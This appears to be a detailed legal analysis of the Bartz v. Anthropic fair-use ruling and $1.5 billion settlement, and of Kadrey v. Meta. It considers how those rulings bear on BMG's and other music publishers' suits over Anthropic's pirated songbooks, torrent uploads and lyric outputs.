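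"The entire premise of fair-use doctrine is that the defendant lacked permission," Anthropic wrote in a brief quoted in MediaPost's *Anthropic Presses For Fast Appeal In Copyright Fight*. If so, calling a copy pirated adds nothing, because the court still has to decide whether the copying was lawful. This is a serious objection to Alsup's broad remark that piracy can never be fair. It is weaker against his actual decision, which was based on Anthropic's taking for free a library it could have bought.

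Alsup's reasoning about the market harm from the pirated copies has a weakness. Anthropic pointed out that it could have bought second-hand copies or borrowed books from a library, and the authors would have received nothing either way. Many of the books it later bought were used. Alsup replied only that Anthropic had not done those things when it downloaded the pirated copies. His reply shows that Anthropic took the books without paying, but not that the authors lost a sale for every copy.

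No appeals court has settled these questions. Alsup refused to allow an early appeal, reasoning that the appeals court should have a full trial record, and the settlement then ended the case.

### What Alsup did not decide

Alsup ordered a trial on the pirated library and on damages, including whether the infringement was wilful. Buying a book after pirating it would not cancel Anthropic's liability, but it might reduce the award.

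Alsup refused to rule for Anthropic on the pirated copies, but he did not enter judgment against it. In July 2025 he wrote that the fair-use order "makes clear that Anthropic is liable for all pirated copies". Less than four weeks later, in refusing to pause the case, he wrote that Anthropic would have "every opportunity" to prove fair use at trial, where the jury would find the facts and the judge would apply the law. The later statement describes the status of the case more accurately, though he had left little doubt that he leaned against Anthropic.

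The judge also did not decide whether fair use covered the copies that engineers had made from the library for purposes other than training, because there was too little evidence about them.

The ruling did not decide whether Claude had given any user an infringing copy of the authors' books, because they had not alleged it. Alsup said repeatedly that such a claim would make "a different case". The authors sued only over the right to reproduce their books, and expressly not over adaptations, while BMG claims infringement of its reproduction, adaptation and distribution rights.

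The omission of distribution matters most for the torrenting claim. Alsup described Anthropic's use of BitTorrent in some detail, including that Mann set the program to pause if the disk filled up. But he made no finding about how much Anthropic had uploaded, or whether uploading broke the law. BMG can use the authors' case to show that Anthropic ran BitTorrent, but the case gives it almost no help in proving that Anthropic distributed songs to other users.

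### How well the reasoning fits songs

BMG's case is before a different judge, Eumi K. Lee, according to PayAuthors. She and Alsup belong to the same federal trial court, but one trial judge's ruling does not bind another. Lee can adopt Alsup's reasoning, follow Chhabria's or work out her own. A decision by the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, would bind her.

If she does follow Alsup, his reasoning applies easily to a song in a pirated songbook. The songbook would have come in the same download as the authors' books and been kept in the same library. Anthropic could have bought most songbooks, as it could have bought novels. The nature of the work and the amount taken would count against Anthropic, as they did with the authors' books.

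The ruling fits BMG's claim less closely on market harm. When a songbook sale is lost, the print publisher loses money first, and the owners of perhaps twenty songs share the lost royalty, so the loss for any one song may be pennies. This would not save Anthropic under Alsup's approach, since he looked at the effect of allowing the practice generally, but a judge who wanted evidence of actual harm might find BMG's argument less persuasive.

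Under the same ruling, BMG is unlikely to succeed with a claim over songbooks that Anthropic bought and scanned. The reasoning that Anthropic paid for a copy and kept only one applies to music as well as prose. BMG would have a stronger claim over what Anthropic did with the scans afterwards.

Alsup's reasons for approving the scans give some indirect support to BMG's claim about uploading. He approved them partly because Anthropic had added no copies and shared none, and he contrasted this with Napster, the file-sharing service whose users passed millions of copies to strangers. Uploading through BitTorrent is much closer to Napster than to keeping a scanned book in a private archive. If BMG can prove that Anthropic uploaded its songs, Alsup's reasoning offers Anthropic no obvious defense.

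The piracy ruling does not readily cover lyrics scraped from public websites. Alsup objected that Anthropic took copies it could have bought, whereas a lyric site shows the words to every visitor for free. He also distinguished cases about search engines, because a search engine may pick up pirated pictures only in the course of indexing the whole web. A company that scrapes billions of pages and collects some lyrics along the way looks more like a search engine than like someone torrenting LibGen. Alsup noted that Anthropic's library may have held book reviews, blog posts and other material quoting the authors' books, but neither side raised those copies, and he did not rule on them. BMG could argue that keeping scraped lyrics forever is also a library use, but it would be asking Lee to extend the ruling.

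The part of the ruling that favours Anthropic also helps it less in a case about songs. In approving training, Alsup relied heavily on the absence of infringing answers when he discussed the purpose of the copying, the amount taken and the effect on the market. A lyric usually runs to a few hundred words, so a model that has memorised it can reproduce all of it in one reply, and BMG alleges that Claude has done so. Such replies could also undercut the established trade in licences to display lyrics, whereas the authors could point only to a possible market in licences for training.

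Alsup might still have found training on lyrics fair. He assessed each use separately, and a judge who did the same could find the training fair whether or not Claude's recitals of lyrics infringed. PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026) summarises the publishers' argument in the first Concord case that Anthropic defeated its own defence by saying it had no particular need for their lyrics. Alsup's holding that no individual book needed to be indispensable would weaken that argument.

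Lee is weighing these questions in that case, and her remarks so far have been mixed. At an October 2026 hearing she seemed open to the view that training on lyrics is fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*, and wondered aloud how to "slice and dice" the dispute. At a later hearing, covered in Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*, she called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue.

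## The authors' case: the class and the $1.5 billion settlement

After the fair-use ruling, Anthropic still faced a trial over its pirated library, but only against three writers and two companies that held some of their rights. Only six of the pirated books were theirs, so at the legal maximum of $150,000 per work, a jury could have awarded them $900,000. On July 17, 2025, Alsup allowed them to sue on behalf of the owners of a vast number of other books, and seven weeks later Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion.

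### Which books counted

The authors had proposed classes for the pirated books and for the books that Anthropic bought and scanned. In his order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Alsup certified only a class for LibGen and PiLiMi. Its members were the owners of the exclusive right to reproduce any book that Anthropic had downloaded from those two libraries, if the book met three conditions:

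- It had an ISBN, the standard number for an edition of a book, or an ASIN, the number Amazon gives to items it sells. These numbers let both sides match a file to a copyright registration.
- The owner had registered it with the Copyright Office within five years of publication. Courts presume that such a registration is valid.
- The registration came before Anthropic downloaded the book, or within three months of publication. This made every member eligible for statutory damages.

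Alsup wrote that the class was "not limited to authors". A publisher often holds the legal right to reproduce a book, while the author who gave up that right in return for royalties is its "beneficial" owner. The class included both, but they would share a single recovery for each work, even if Anthropic had copied it from both libraries.

The authors proposed to use the LibGen catalogue, which Ben Mann had downloaded along with the books, to show what Anthropic had copied. An Anthropic employee swore that the company had never relied on the catalogue to identify particular LibGen books. Alsup thought the authors could still argue to a jury that Anthropic had adopted it as its own list of what it took. Anthropic's expert pointed to errors in LibGen, but he had counted only about one error report for every 400 books. BMG could use the catalogue to make the same argument as the authors about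 any songbook listed in it.

The authors' expert, Ben Zhao, proposed identifying doubtful files by comparing the text itself. His program split a known book into sentences, dropped those shorter than ten words, turned the rest into short codes and looked for the same codes in Anthropic's files. He found the named authors' books in LibGen this way. The method would need changes for songs, because many lines of lyrics have fewer than ten words. Scanned songbooks would also need their text extracted from the page images first.

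Alsup left Books3 out of the class because its poor filenames and incomplete files made the books too hard to identify. Even a filename with the right title and author could fit several editions, each with its own copyright. The authors had not found a convincing way to identify the books, and Alsup did not want to keep the copyright owners of the LibGen and PiLiMi books waiting while they looked for one.

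Alsup objected to identifying so many books in one lawsuit, but BMG would have to identify only the two songbooks. He did not decide that copying Books3 was lawful, so the order does not weaken BMG's allegations about them.

The class for scanned books failed mainly because Alsup had already ruled that the scanning was fair use.

### How the class changed the stakes

Statutory damages start at $750 per work for ordinary infringement and can reach $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so the total depends heavily on the number of works.

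| Works | At $750 each | At $150,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (the named authors' pirated books) | $4,500 | $900,000 |
| 482,460 (the final list for the settlement) | $362 million | $72.4 billion |
| 5 million (the number Anthropic used in opposing the class) | $3.75 billion | $750 billion |

Anthropic cited the largest of these figures in arguing against the class, warning of "ruinous statutory damages". Alsup replied that Ninth Circuit precedent did not allow him to refuse to certify a class on the grounds that the defendant might owe an enormous sum. Congress had set the amounts, and he thought it would be perverse if copying more gave a defendant more impunity.

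Nobody knew in July 2025 how many books would qualify. The final list has about 7% as many works as the seven million files Anthropic had, partly because many of the files were duplicates or not books, and partly because owners had never registered many of the titles, according to Publishers Weekly's *Anthropic Agrees to Pay $1.5 Billion to Settle Copyright Lawsuit*. Anthropic still faced possible damages of at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and a jury could have awarded far more if it found the infringement wilful. Avery Williams, a lawyer at McKool Smith, told The Recorder after the class order that the potential damages might soon motivate Anthropic to settle.

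Time was also short. The authors had to file their list of books by September 1, and the trial was due to begin on December 1. Anthropic had asked the Ninth Circuit to review the class order but settled before the court acted, so no appeals court reviewed Alsup's decision to certify the class.

The authors also had reasons to settle. Alsup considered their case on the downloading strong but not certain, and if they lost at trial, the whole class would get nothing. The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, explains in its *Anthropic Settlement FAQ* that courts rarely award the maximum damages, particularly for a large number of works. Anthropic would almost certainly have challenged a large verdict, which could have delayed payment for years.

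### What Anthropic agreed to pay

The authors and Anthropic signed the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) on September 5, 2025. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion plus interest, and another $3,000 for each work added to the list beyond 500,000. The final list had 482,460 works, so Anthropic owed nothing extra. The $1.5 billion comes to about $3,109 per listed work.

Lawyers' fees and costs come out of the same fund. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, awarded the class's lawyers $101.6 million in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). They had first asked for $300 million and then for $187.5 million. She also approved $2.6 million for past expenses, reserved $18.2 million for future ones and gave $15,000 to each of the three class representatives. These deductions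 leave about $1.38 billion before interest, or $2,855 per listed work.

Owners of claimed works receive more than that, because they also get the money for unclaimed works. By April 16, 2026, owners had claimed 440,490 works, or 91.3% of the list. The fund divided among those works comes to about $3,127 each. The usual figure of $3,000 per book is therefore roughly right both before fees, when divided among all listed works, and after fees, when divided among only the claimed ones.

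The owners of each book then divide the money. The Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Post Webinar QA* (2025) describes an equal split between author and publisher as typical, which would give each about $1,500. For educational books, the shares depend on the publishing contract.

### What the owners gave up, and what Anthropic must destroy

Class members gave up their claims over Anthropic's past torrenting, scanning, storage and use of the listed works, including training, in return for the money. The release expressly covers "uploading and seeding", although the authors had sued only over the right to reproduce their books. It also covers scanning, which Alsup had already approved. The payment for each book therefore settled several claims, some much weaker than others.

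The release covers only the works on the list and only conduct up to August 25, 2025. It gives Anthropic no licence to train on those works in future. Class members also kept any claims about Claude's answers. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out in *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025) that they kept these claims even where an answer infringes one of the listed books.

Anthropic also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi, and any copies made from them, within 30 days of the final judgment. It may keep its scans of printed books. The agreement does not require it to destroy Books3.

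Destroying the files could have harmed BMG's case, since BMG needs them to show which songs Anthropic copied. But Anthropic does not have to destroy anything it has a legal duty to preserve. BMG sued four months before the final judgment, so Anthropic presumably had to keep any files relevant to BMG's claims.

Another clause may hurt BMG's case more. Anthropic stated in the agreement that no part of LibGen or PiLiMi was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. Martínez-Olguín later quoted this statement when she rejected requests for further remedies, including the deletion of Anthropic's models.

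The statement seems to conflict with Alsup's account, in which Anthropic had trained on portions of all three pirated collections. Both could be true if Anthropic used the LibGen and PiLiMi books only in models that it never released commercially. No court has tested the statement, and Anthropic made it in a contract meant to end a lawsuit. If it is accurate, Anthropic did not train any commercial version of Claude on lyrics from LibGen's copies of songbooks. BMG could still sue over the download, the storage and any uploading, but much of its claim about later training on torrented songbooks would fail. The statement does not mention Books3, so it does not affect that part of BMG's case.

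### Approval and payment

Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in autumn 2025. In his October opinion in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he kept substantially the same class but limited it to books on an agreed list. Owners had until February 9, 2026, to opt out and keep the right to sue separately. They submitted 350 valid requests in time, covering 1,802 works.

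Martínez-Olguín held a hearing in May 2026 and gave the settlement final approval on July 20. The court had received 54 objections and comments. Some objectors thought $3,000 was too little when the law allows $150,000. She answered that they had not realistically weighed the risks of a trial, and that even a victory might not last, because a verdict of many billions could raise constitutional problems. Others complained that their books were missing from the list. She overruled those objections too, because the owners of unlisted books had not given up any claims.

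Anthropic agreed to pay in four instalments: $300 million after preliminary approval, $300 million after final approval, $450 million within one year of preliminary approval, and $450 million within two years of it. A large fundraising or stock-market flotation would make the later payments due sooner. Anthropic went public in November 2026, which made the last $450 million due within 30 days, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026).

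The first three instalments add up to 70% of the total, and the owners' first payments are about 70% of what they are due. These payments were scheduled for the week of November 23, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, reported that week that they were for $2,203.56 per work and covered nearly 450,000 works. If that is 70% of a full award, the full award would be about $3,150, slightly more than the estimate above, perhaps because of interest. Book publishers are being paid as well as authors, and Bloomsbury announced on December 7 that it had received £7.2 million, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomsbury Reports £7.2 Million First Receipt From Anthropic Settlement* (2026).

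The period for appeals in *Bartz v Anthropic* ended on August 19, according to Pawlak (2026). Two law firms that received no share of the fees have appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*. Under the agreement, an appeal over fees alone does not delay the settlement, but an appeal against the settlement itself would have delayed the payments. The payments went ahead, which suggests that nobody is appealing the settlement itself.

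### Songbooks and music publishers

The class order, the settlement agreement and the final approval order do not mention songbooks or sheet music. The settlement's administrator does not publish the full list of works, but BMG can search its website by title, author, publisher or identifying number to check whether a particular songbook is on the list.

The class definition does not exclude songbooks. A songbook with an ISBN and a timely registration would count as a "book" if Anthropic had downloaded it from LibGen or PiLiMi. Sheet music for a single song is less likely to qualify, since it may carry only an ISMN, a separate number for printed music, and would then need an ASIN from Amazon to qualify.

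A music publisher could also have been a class member, because membership depended on owning the right to reproduce a listed book. But a specialist print publisher often produces a songbook under licence and may register it in its own name, while companies such as BMG still own the songs. If the print publisher took the settlement money, it could give up its own claims over the book but not BMG's claims over the songs.

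Anthropic could also argue that BMG belongs to the class as a beneficial owner. If BMG had given a print publisher the exclusive right to print a song in return for royalties, as an author might do with a novel, Anthropic could call it a beneficial owner of the right to reproduce the songbook. BMG sued in March 2026, after the deadline for opting out, so if it were a class member, ignoring the settlement would not exempt it from the release.

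BMG can reasonably reply that the list identifies each work by its copyright registration number, and that a song with its own registration is a different work from a book that contains it. Martínez-Olguín held that claims over works not on the list survive, even where those works seem to meet the other conditions for the class. The argument for a release is strongest if BMG owns the copyright in a listed songbook. BMG may then have given up its claims over Anthropic's past copying of that book, possibly including a copy in Books3, because the release covers the use of listed works without specifying a source.

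Based on the public documents, the release probably does not cover most of BMG's piracy claim. It does not affect BMG's claims about lyrics in Claude's answers, or any claim about conduct after August 25, 2025. In one clause, Anthropic acknowledged that Oppenheim + Zebrak, a law firm that helped coordinate the book publishers' side of the settlement, might continue litigating against it in the first Concord case. This suggests that the parties expected lawsuits over lyrics to continue, but the clause concerns what the lawyers may do and does not define which claims survive.

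### What the settlement can prove in BMG's case

In the settlement agreement, Anthropic says it is "not agreeing that it acted unlawfully" in torrenting, scanning or training on the listed works, and the class members did not agree that it had acted lawfully.

Final approval did not resolve that disagreement. Martínez-Olguín had to decide whether the deal was fair, reasonable and adequate for the class, not whether Anthropic had infringed anyone's copyright, so her approval sets no precedent on piracy or fair use for Judge Lee to follow in BMG's case.

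BMG would also struggle to put the settlement before a jury. The authors and Anthropic agreed that, as far as the law allows, nobody should use it as evidence of liability in another case. BMG did not sign that agreement, but Rule 408 of the Federal Rules of Evidence also restricts the use of a settlement to prove the validity or value of a disputed claim. BMG might argue that the rule does not apply because its claim differs enough from the authors'. But the settlement does not make Anthropic's messages, download records or catalogues inadmissible.

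BMG's lawyers can still use the settlement outside the courtroom as evidence of what one defendant would pay to avoid a trial. Alsup noted that $3,000 was four times the $750 minimum, which he called the most common award in copyright cases. But the class was so large that each additional $1,000 per book would have cost Anthropic $482 million, which gave it a strong reason to resist a higher rate. Anthropic could afford to pay much more than $3,000 each for a few hundred songs. It would also be under less pressure to settle, because a claim of that size could not threaten it with damages in the billions.

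## Kadrey v. Meta: a different view of the same kind of download

On June 25, 2025, two days after Alsup's fair-use ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025) that Meta's copying of thirteen authors' books to train its Llama language models was fair use. Like Anthropic, Meta had downloaded the books from shadow libraries.

Meta first tried to buy licences. Its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million, but only one publisher named a price, and publishers generally did not hold the rights Meta needed. Meanwhile, in October 2022, Meta downloaded LibGen to see whether its books were worth training on. In spring 2023, after the question reached chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, the company decided to train on them. In early 2024 it added Anna's Archive, which combines LibGen, Z-Library and other shadow libraries. Meta torrented both collections,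 and its downloads included at least 666 copies of the thirteen authors' books.

### Why the download took its purpose from training

Chhabria agreed with Alsup that downloading a book is a different use from copying it during training. But he held that a court must consider the download in light of its ultimate purpose, which for Meta was to train Llama. Because he found the training transformative, he found the download transformative too. He relied on the Google Books case, in which an appeals court had judged Google's scanning of whole books by its purpose of creating a searchable database.

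The authors objected that Meta had downloaded the same libraries several times and had not trained on every copy. Chhabria found that training was the goal of every download they identified. Trying out LibGen was "a reasonable first step", and comparing its contents with publishers' catalogues involved no further copying. Even if Meta had made some unnecessary copies, fair use does not require a company to make as few as possible.

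He also rejected the argument that piracy can never be fair use, because that argument assumes the answer to the question before the court. The source of the books could still matter if, for instance, Meta's downloads had brought the shadow libraries advertising revenue, but the authors had no evidence of that.

Alsup had counted each pirated copy as a lost sale. Chhabria thought the loss of isolated sales to AI developers was too minor to outweigh a purpose as transformative as training. He gave the example of a researcher who downloads pirated books to write an article about shadow libraries, which he said would almost certainly be fair use. The comparison is not very close, as he partly conceded, because the researcher may have nowhere else to get the material, whereas Meta could have bought many of the books.

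### One songbook under both approaches

Suppose Anthropic torrented a songbook from PiLiMi, kept the file in its central library and trained a model on it.

| Question | Alsup | Chhabria |
|---|---|---|
| What was the download for? | Building a permanent library, which is a use of its own | Training, if that was the ultimate purpose |
| Does the unpaid price of the songbook matter? | Yes, the pirated copy replaced a sale | Not enough to outweigh the training |
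| Was the training fair? | Yes | Yes, unless it does serious harm to the market for the songs |
| What does BMG most need to prove? | That Anthropic pirated the songbook and kept it | That training on lyrics harms the market |

Under Alsup's approach, BMG could win on the download even if the training was lawful. Chhabria's approach would require BMG to defeat the fair use defence of the training first, and BMG would gain little from showing that Anthropic had pirated a songbook rather than bought and scanned it.

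The result is less clear for a songbook that Anthropic never trained on. Chhabria had no evidence that Meta kept anything like Anthropic's central library, and he might have seen keeping such a library as a separate purpose. Anthropic would presumably reply that it collected every book as a candidate for training and that sorting through them is part of the work of training.

This reply is harder for Anthropic to make because it said in the authors' settlement that it used no LibGen or PiLiMi data in its commercial models. Chhabria's reasoning depends on the link between the downloads and training, and Anthropic's statement weakens that link. Anthropic could point to experiments with unreleased models, since Chhabria accepted Meta's early tests of LibGen, but Meta went on to train its released models on LibGen books.

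### Market dilution

Chhabria considered three ways in which training might harm the market for a book. The first is that the model reproduces the text, but neither side's expert could get Llama to produce more than 50 tokens of any of the authors' books. The second is the loss of fees for training licences. He refused to count these fees because the copyright owner in any fair-use case loses the fee for the disputed use, so counting it would decide every case in the owner's favour.

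The third is market dilution. A model trained on copyrighted works may help people produce so many competing works that the originals lose sales, even if none of the new works copies any protected text. An ordinary case involves a single later work that can take only a few sales from the original, but a language model can generate millions of works. For this reason, he called Alsup's comparison with teaching schoolchildren to write "inapt". He expected the damage to vary, since readers would still look for Agatha Christie's books but might never notice a new mystery writer.

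Chhabria thought this argument would often win, but the authors had barely made it. They left it out of their complaint and later pointed to an expert's brief discussion of AI-written books on Amazon. Meta's expert found no discernible effect on the authors' sales shortly after Llama 3's release. Chhabria therefore ruled for Meta, but stressed that his decision bound only these thirteen authors and did not make Meta's training lawful in general.

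The theory is open to challenge. The law firm Fenwick notes in *Two federal courts rule that reproduction of books to train LLMs* that Alsup's rejection of it was consistent with Ninth Circuit precedent, including *Sega v. Accolade*. Chhabria answered that Accolade had copied code to reach its functional parts, while a language model writes better because it has learned from authors' creative expression. But copyright does not protect style or genre, and it normally allows competition from works that share only those. Chhabria did not need to endorse the theory to decide the case, since the authors lost anyway, and Judge Lee is free to reject it.

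BMG pleads market dilution, so it has avoided the authors' first mistake. It would still need evidence on the four points that Chhabria found missing:

- Claude can write works of the relevant kind. This is easy to show for lyrics, since anyone can ask Claude for some.
- Those works compete with BMG's songs. Claude's lyrics come without a recording or a singer, so BMG would have to show that people turn them into songs, or use them in some other way, in place of songs from its catalogue.
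- The competition costs BMG money, or is likely to. Royalty and licensing figures could show this, if BMG can separate Claude's effect from that of other AI models and of changes in the music business. Someone who wants "Uptown Funk" is unlikely to accept a substitute, so BMG might find better evidence among its lesser-known songs.
- Copying protected works makes the harm worse. The right comparison is with a Claude that had no copyrighted lyrics to learn from, rather than with a world without Claude. Anthropic's own tests of different training data might help here.

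BMG does not formally carry the burden of proof on any of these points. But if Anthropic offers evidence that sales have not fallen, as Meta did, BMG will need its own data. BMG can also point to the whole lyrics that Claude allegedly reproduced, a more direct harm that the authors could not show.

### Meta's uploads

Chhabria's ruling covered only the copies Meta made for itself. He left open whether Meta had also distributed the books by uploading pieces to other BitTorrent users. The parties call uploading during a download "leeching" and uploading after it "seeding". A Meta engineer wrote a script to prevent seeding, but apparently not leeching.

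The authors had added this claim in January 2025. Chhabria accepted that they had not delayed unduly, noting that an earlier reference to torrenting in the case had indicated that Meta was not doing it, according to PayAuthors' *Judge lets authors amend their complaint against Meta* (2026). Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey, Meta disagree on how to proceed* (2025) recounts that after the fair-use ruling, Meta wanted to pause the claim while the authors appealed, but the authors wanted more evidence. The claim went ahead slowly. A schedule set in March 2026 puts the summary judgment hearing on February 25, 2027, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey v. Meta gets scheduling order* (2026). Chhabria has not yet ruled on whether Meta's uploading infringed the authors' rights.

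In 2026 Meta argued that any uploading was "part-and-parcel" of a fair use, because BitTorrent users upload to one another by design. Ernesto Van der Sar describes this defence in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*, an article for the file-sharing news site TorrentFreak. Chhabria had already accepted that uploading might not need separate treatment if Meta could not have got the books without it, but he doubted that it was necessary, because users can change BitTorrent's default settings.

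Meta's later disclosures make the defence look weak for LibGen. In August 2026, Meta admitted that it had obtained parts of LibGen by direct download as well as by torrent, and that some uploading had taken place, according to PayAuthors' *Meta's answer in Hobbs v. Meta admits downloading LibGen by direct download* (2026). One engineer directly downloaded about seven million LibGen files in 2023, according to testimony covered in PayAuthors' *Meta's torrenting witness, now public* (2026), so Meta evidently did not need BitTorrent for those files. Meta has a better argument for Anna's Archive, which it says was available in bulk only by torrent.

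Publishers suing Meta tried to disprove its defence by demanding records of how Anthropic and OpenAI had configured their torrent programs. Anthropic resisted, and its lawyers wrote that such programs "differ in their default upload settings" and in their ability to prevent uploading. Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson refused the demand in September, saying that the publishers' expert could test the programs directly.

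If torrent programs differ as much as Anthropic says, BMG cannot prove that Anthropic uploaded anything just by explaining how BitTorrent normally works. But Anthropic would find it harder to argue that uploading was unavoidable. BMG is suing Anthropic directly, so it has a much stronger claim to Anthropic's records than the publishers did.

### What would prove an upload

A plaintiff needs to know which program the company ran and whether its settings allowed uploads. Hixson has ordered Meta to hand over the command histories of every server it used for torrenting. These histories may show how engineers installed and configured the software. In October 2026 he also told Meta to name everyone who decided to download or torrent the shadow libraries, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026).

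Settings show what a program could do, so the plaintiff also needs evidence that data left the company. Upload totals or network logs would be the most direct evidence, and the people involved can testify. In *Ex-Meta Researcher Torrented Pirated Books Dataset, Deleted It*, Van der Sar reports that, according to rightsholders, former Meta researcher Stephen Roller admitted in testimony that he torrented Books3 and knowingly distributed it. Meta disputes their account. BMG could also question Ben Mann about Anthropic's downloads.

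The hardest step is connecting the uploads to a particular work. Meta argued that even if it had uploaded some of the data, it had not necessarily uploaded any of the authors' books. BMG would face the same objection, and a song is much smaller than a book. Suppose Anthropic uploaded a random tenth of the pieces it downloaded, and one song filled four pieces of a scanned songbook. The chance that Anthropic uploaded at least one of those four pieces would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Among 40 such songs, BMG could expect Anthropic to have uploaded part of about 14, but could not say which ones. A court would also have to decide whether uploading a fragment of a song was enough to infringe.

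BMG needs much less than this to survive a motion to dismiss. In *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss*, Judge Lee (2026), who is also hearing BMG's case, let two owners of adult films proceed with a suit alleging that Meta had downloaded and uploaded their films through BitTorrent to train AI models. She ruled only on the film owners' allegations, not their proof.

### No appellate ruling on pirated sources

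No federal appeals court has decided whether a company may download pirated works to train an AI model. In June 2026 the Kadrey plaintiffs asked Chhabria to let them appeal that question to the Ninth Circuit early, and he refused in July. In his order, quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Chhabria denies Kadrey book authors' motion to seek an interlocutory appeal* (2026), he called the issue "a difficult one" and said Alsup's opinion "makes a good point", but he expected a final judgment in one of the Meta cases before long and wanted the appeals court to consider all the issues together.

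In September 2026 the Third Circuit in Philadelphia issued the first appellate ruling on AI training and fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross Intelligence had trained a legal search tool on material derived from headnotes, the summaries of points of law in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. The court rejected its fair-use defence. Kevin Madigan argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), written for the rightsholders' group Copyright Alliance, that the reasoning threatens companies like Anthropic. But the ruling does not bind courts in California, and the facts are quite different from those in BMG's case. Ross's tool competed directly with Westlaw and did not generate text, and the dispute did not involve books from a shadow library.

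## The other music publishers' suits against Anthropic

BMG's suit was the third by music publishers against Anthropic. Universal, Concord and ABKCO filed the first two, in October 2023 and January 2026, and Judge Lee is hearing all three. Round Hill, Sony and Warner Chappell sued in August 2026. Law360's *Music Co. Accuses Anthropic Of Training Claude On Catalog* covers another suit, in which a music holding company says Anthropic pirated songs from the internet.

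### The first Concord case

Universal Music and other publishers filed the first Concord case in Tennessee in 2023, and it later moved to California. They allege that Anthropic trained Claude on the lyrics of 499 songs and that Claude reproduces those lyrics for users. The case did not include pirated books because, the publishers say, they did not learn about Anthropic's torrenting until July 2025.

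In March 2025 Lee refused the publishers a preliminary injunction, a temporary order before trial, which they had sought to protect a market in licences for AI training. In a passage that the lawyer Barry Sookman (2025) quotes, she wrote that it was "an open question" whether such training was infringement or fair use, and she would not grant an injunction based on licensing rights that nobody had yet established. She also found that money could compensate for any harm, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026).

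The publishers also tried to hold Anthropic responsible for infringement by Claude's users. Lee dismissed those claims in March 2025 because the publishers had not adequately alleged that any user had infringed. She let amended versions proceed that October (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint*, 2025), but the publishers dropped them in April 2026. They later dropped a similar claim from the second Concord case, which Wieduwilt attributes to a Supreme Court decision (*Music publishers drop vicarious claim against Anthropic after Cox ruling*). BMG may well have dropped its two claims of this kind too, which would explain why its CMI claim has moved up to third.

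### Why Lee kept torrenting out of the first case

In August 2025 the publishers asked to add torrenting to the first case, by extending their existing claims to the downloads and bringing new claims over uploading. They said they had discovered the torrenting through Alsup's class order and that LibGen contained more than a thousand illegal copies of sheet music, according to Bloomberg Law's *Music Publishers Want to Add Download Claim to Anthropic AI Suit* (2025).

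Anthropic called the publishers' effort to add piracy claims an attempt to "fundamentally transform this case at the eleventh hour". It said the publishers had had enough time to find the torrenting through discovery, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Piracy claims can't be added to music publishers' copyright case against Anthropic*.

A party that wants to change its complaint late in a case normally has to show good cause, which depends mainly on how promptly it looked for the facts. Lee refused the publishers' request on October 8, 2025. Her written order gives no reasons, according to PayAuthors' *Judge denies music publishers' request to add BitTorrent claims* (2026), but at the hearing she found insufficient cause for the change and said, "I don't see any diligence" (Miller, *Anthropic won't face US claims over shadow libraries from music publishers*, 2025). The publishers have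 since accused Anthropic of concealing the torrenting during discovery. If it did, they had a better excuse for the delay than Lee recognized. She did not decide whether the torrenting was lawful, and the publishers were free to sue over it separately.

On September 8, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen had already given Anthropic three days to hand over the raw text, extracted text and metadata of its LibGen and PiLiMi datasets to the publishers, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Anthropic to give music publishers the text and metadata* (2026). Anthropic also had to supply unredacted briefs from the authors' case. Van Keulen put off the publishers' request for all documents about Anthropic's use of BitTorrent until Lee had ruled on the new claims. The order therefore covered the contents of the pirated books, but not the full record of how Anthropic had acquired them or what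 it had uploaded.

### The second Concord case

The publishers filed their torrenting claim as a new suit on January 28, 2026. They listed 714 songs for that claim and another 20,517 for claims about Claude's training and answers, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers file a second suit against Anthropic* (2026). To avoid repeating the first case, they limited the training claim to later Claude models.

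Music Business Worldwide describes the suit as one for more than $3 billion over torrenting, but that figure must come mainly from the longer list of 20,517 songs. At the maximum of $150,000 per song, damages would be $3.08 billion for that list and $107 million for the 714 songs on the torrenting list.

BMG is suing only the company, whereas the Concord publishers also named Dario Amodei and Ben Mann as defendants. They set out their evidence against the two men in Concord Music Group's *Exhibit C Redline of First Amended Complaint against Complaint* (2026), an April revision. Much of it became public through the authors' case:

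- Mann had already downloaded part of LibGen while working at OpenAI, and had discussed using it with Amodei.
- At Anthropic, Mann talked to Amodei, chief science officer Jared Kaplan and other leaders before torrenting LibGen. Company policy required senior leaders to approve new datasets.
- Amodei had called LibGen "sketchy". He also discussed with the head of pretraining what it would cost to buy all the books in it.
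- On June 7, 2021, Mann wrote in a Slack message that he was "pulling libgen".
- Two other employees torrented PiLiMi in July 2022. One of them described its contents as coming from "a popular (and illegal) library".

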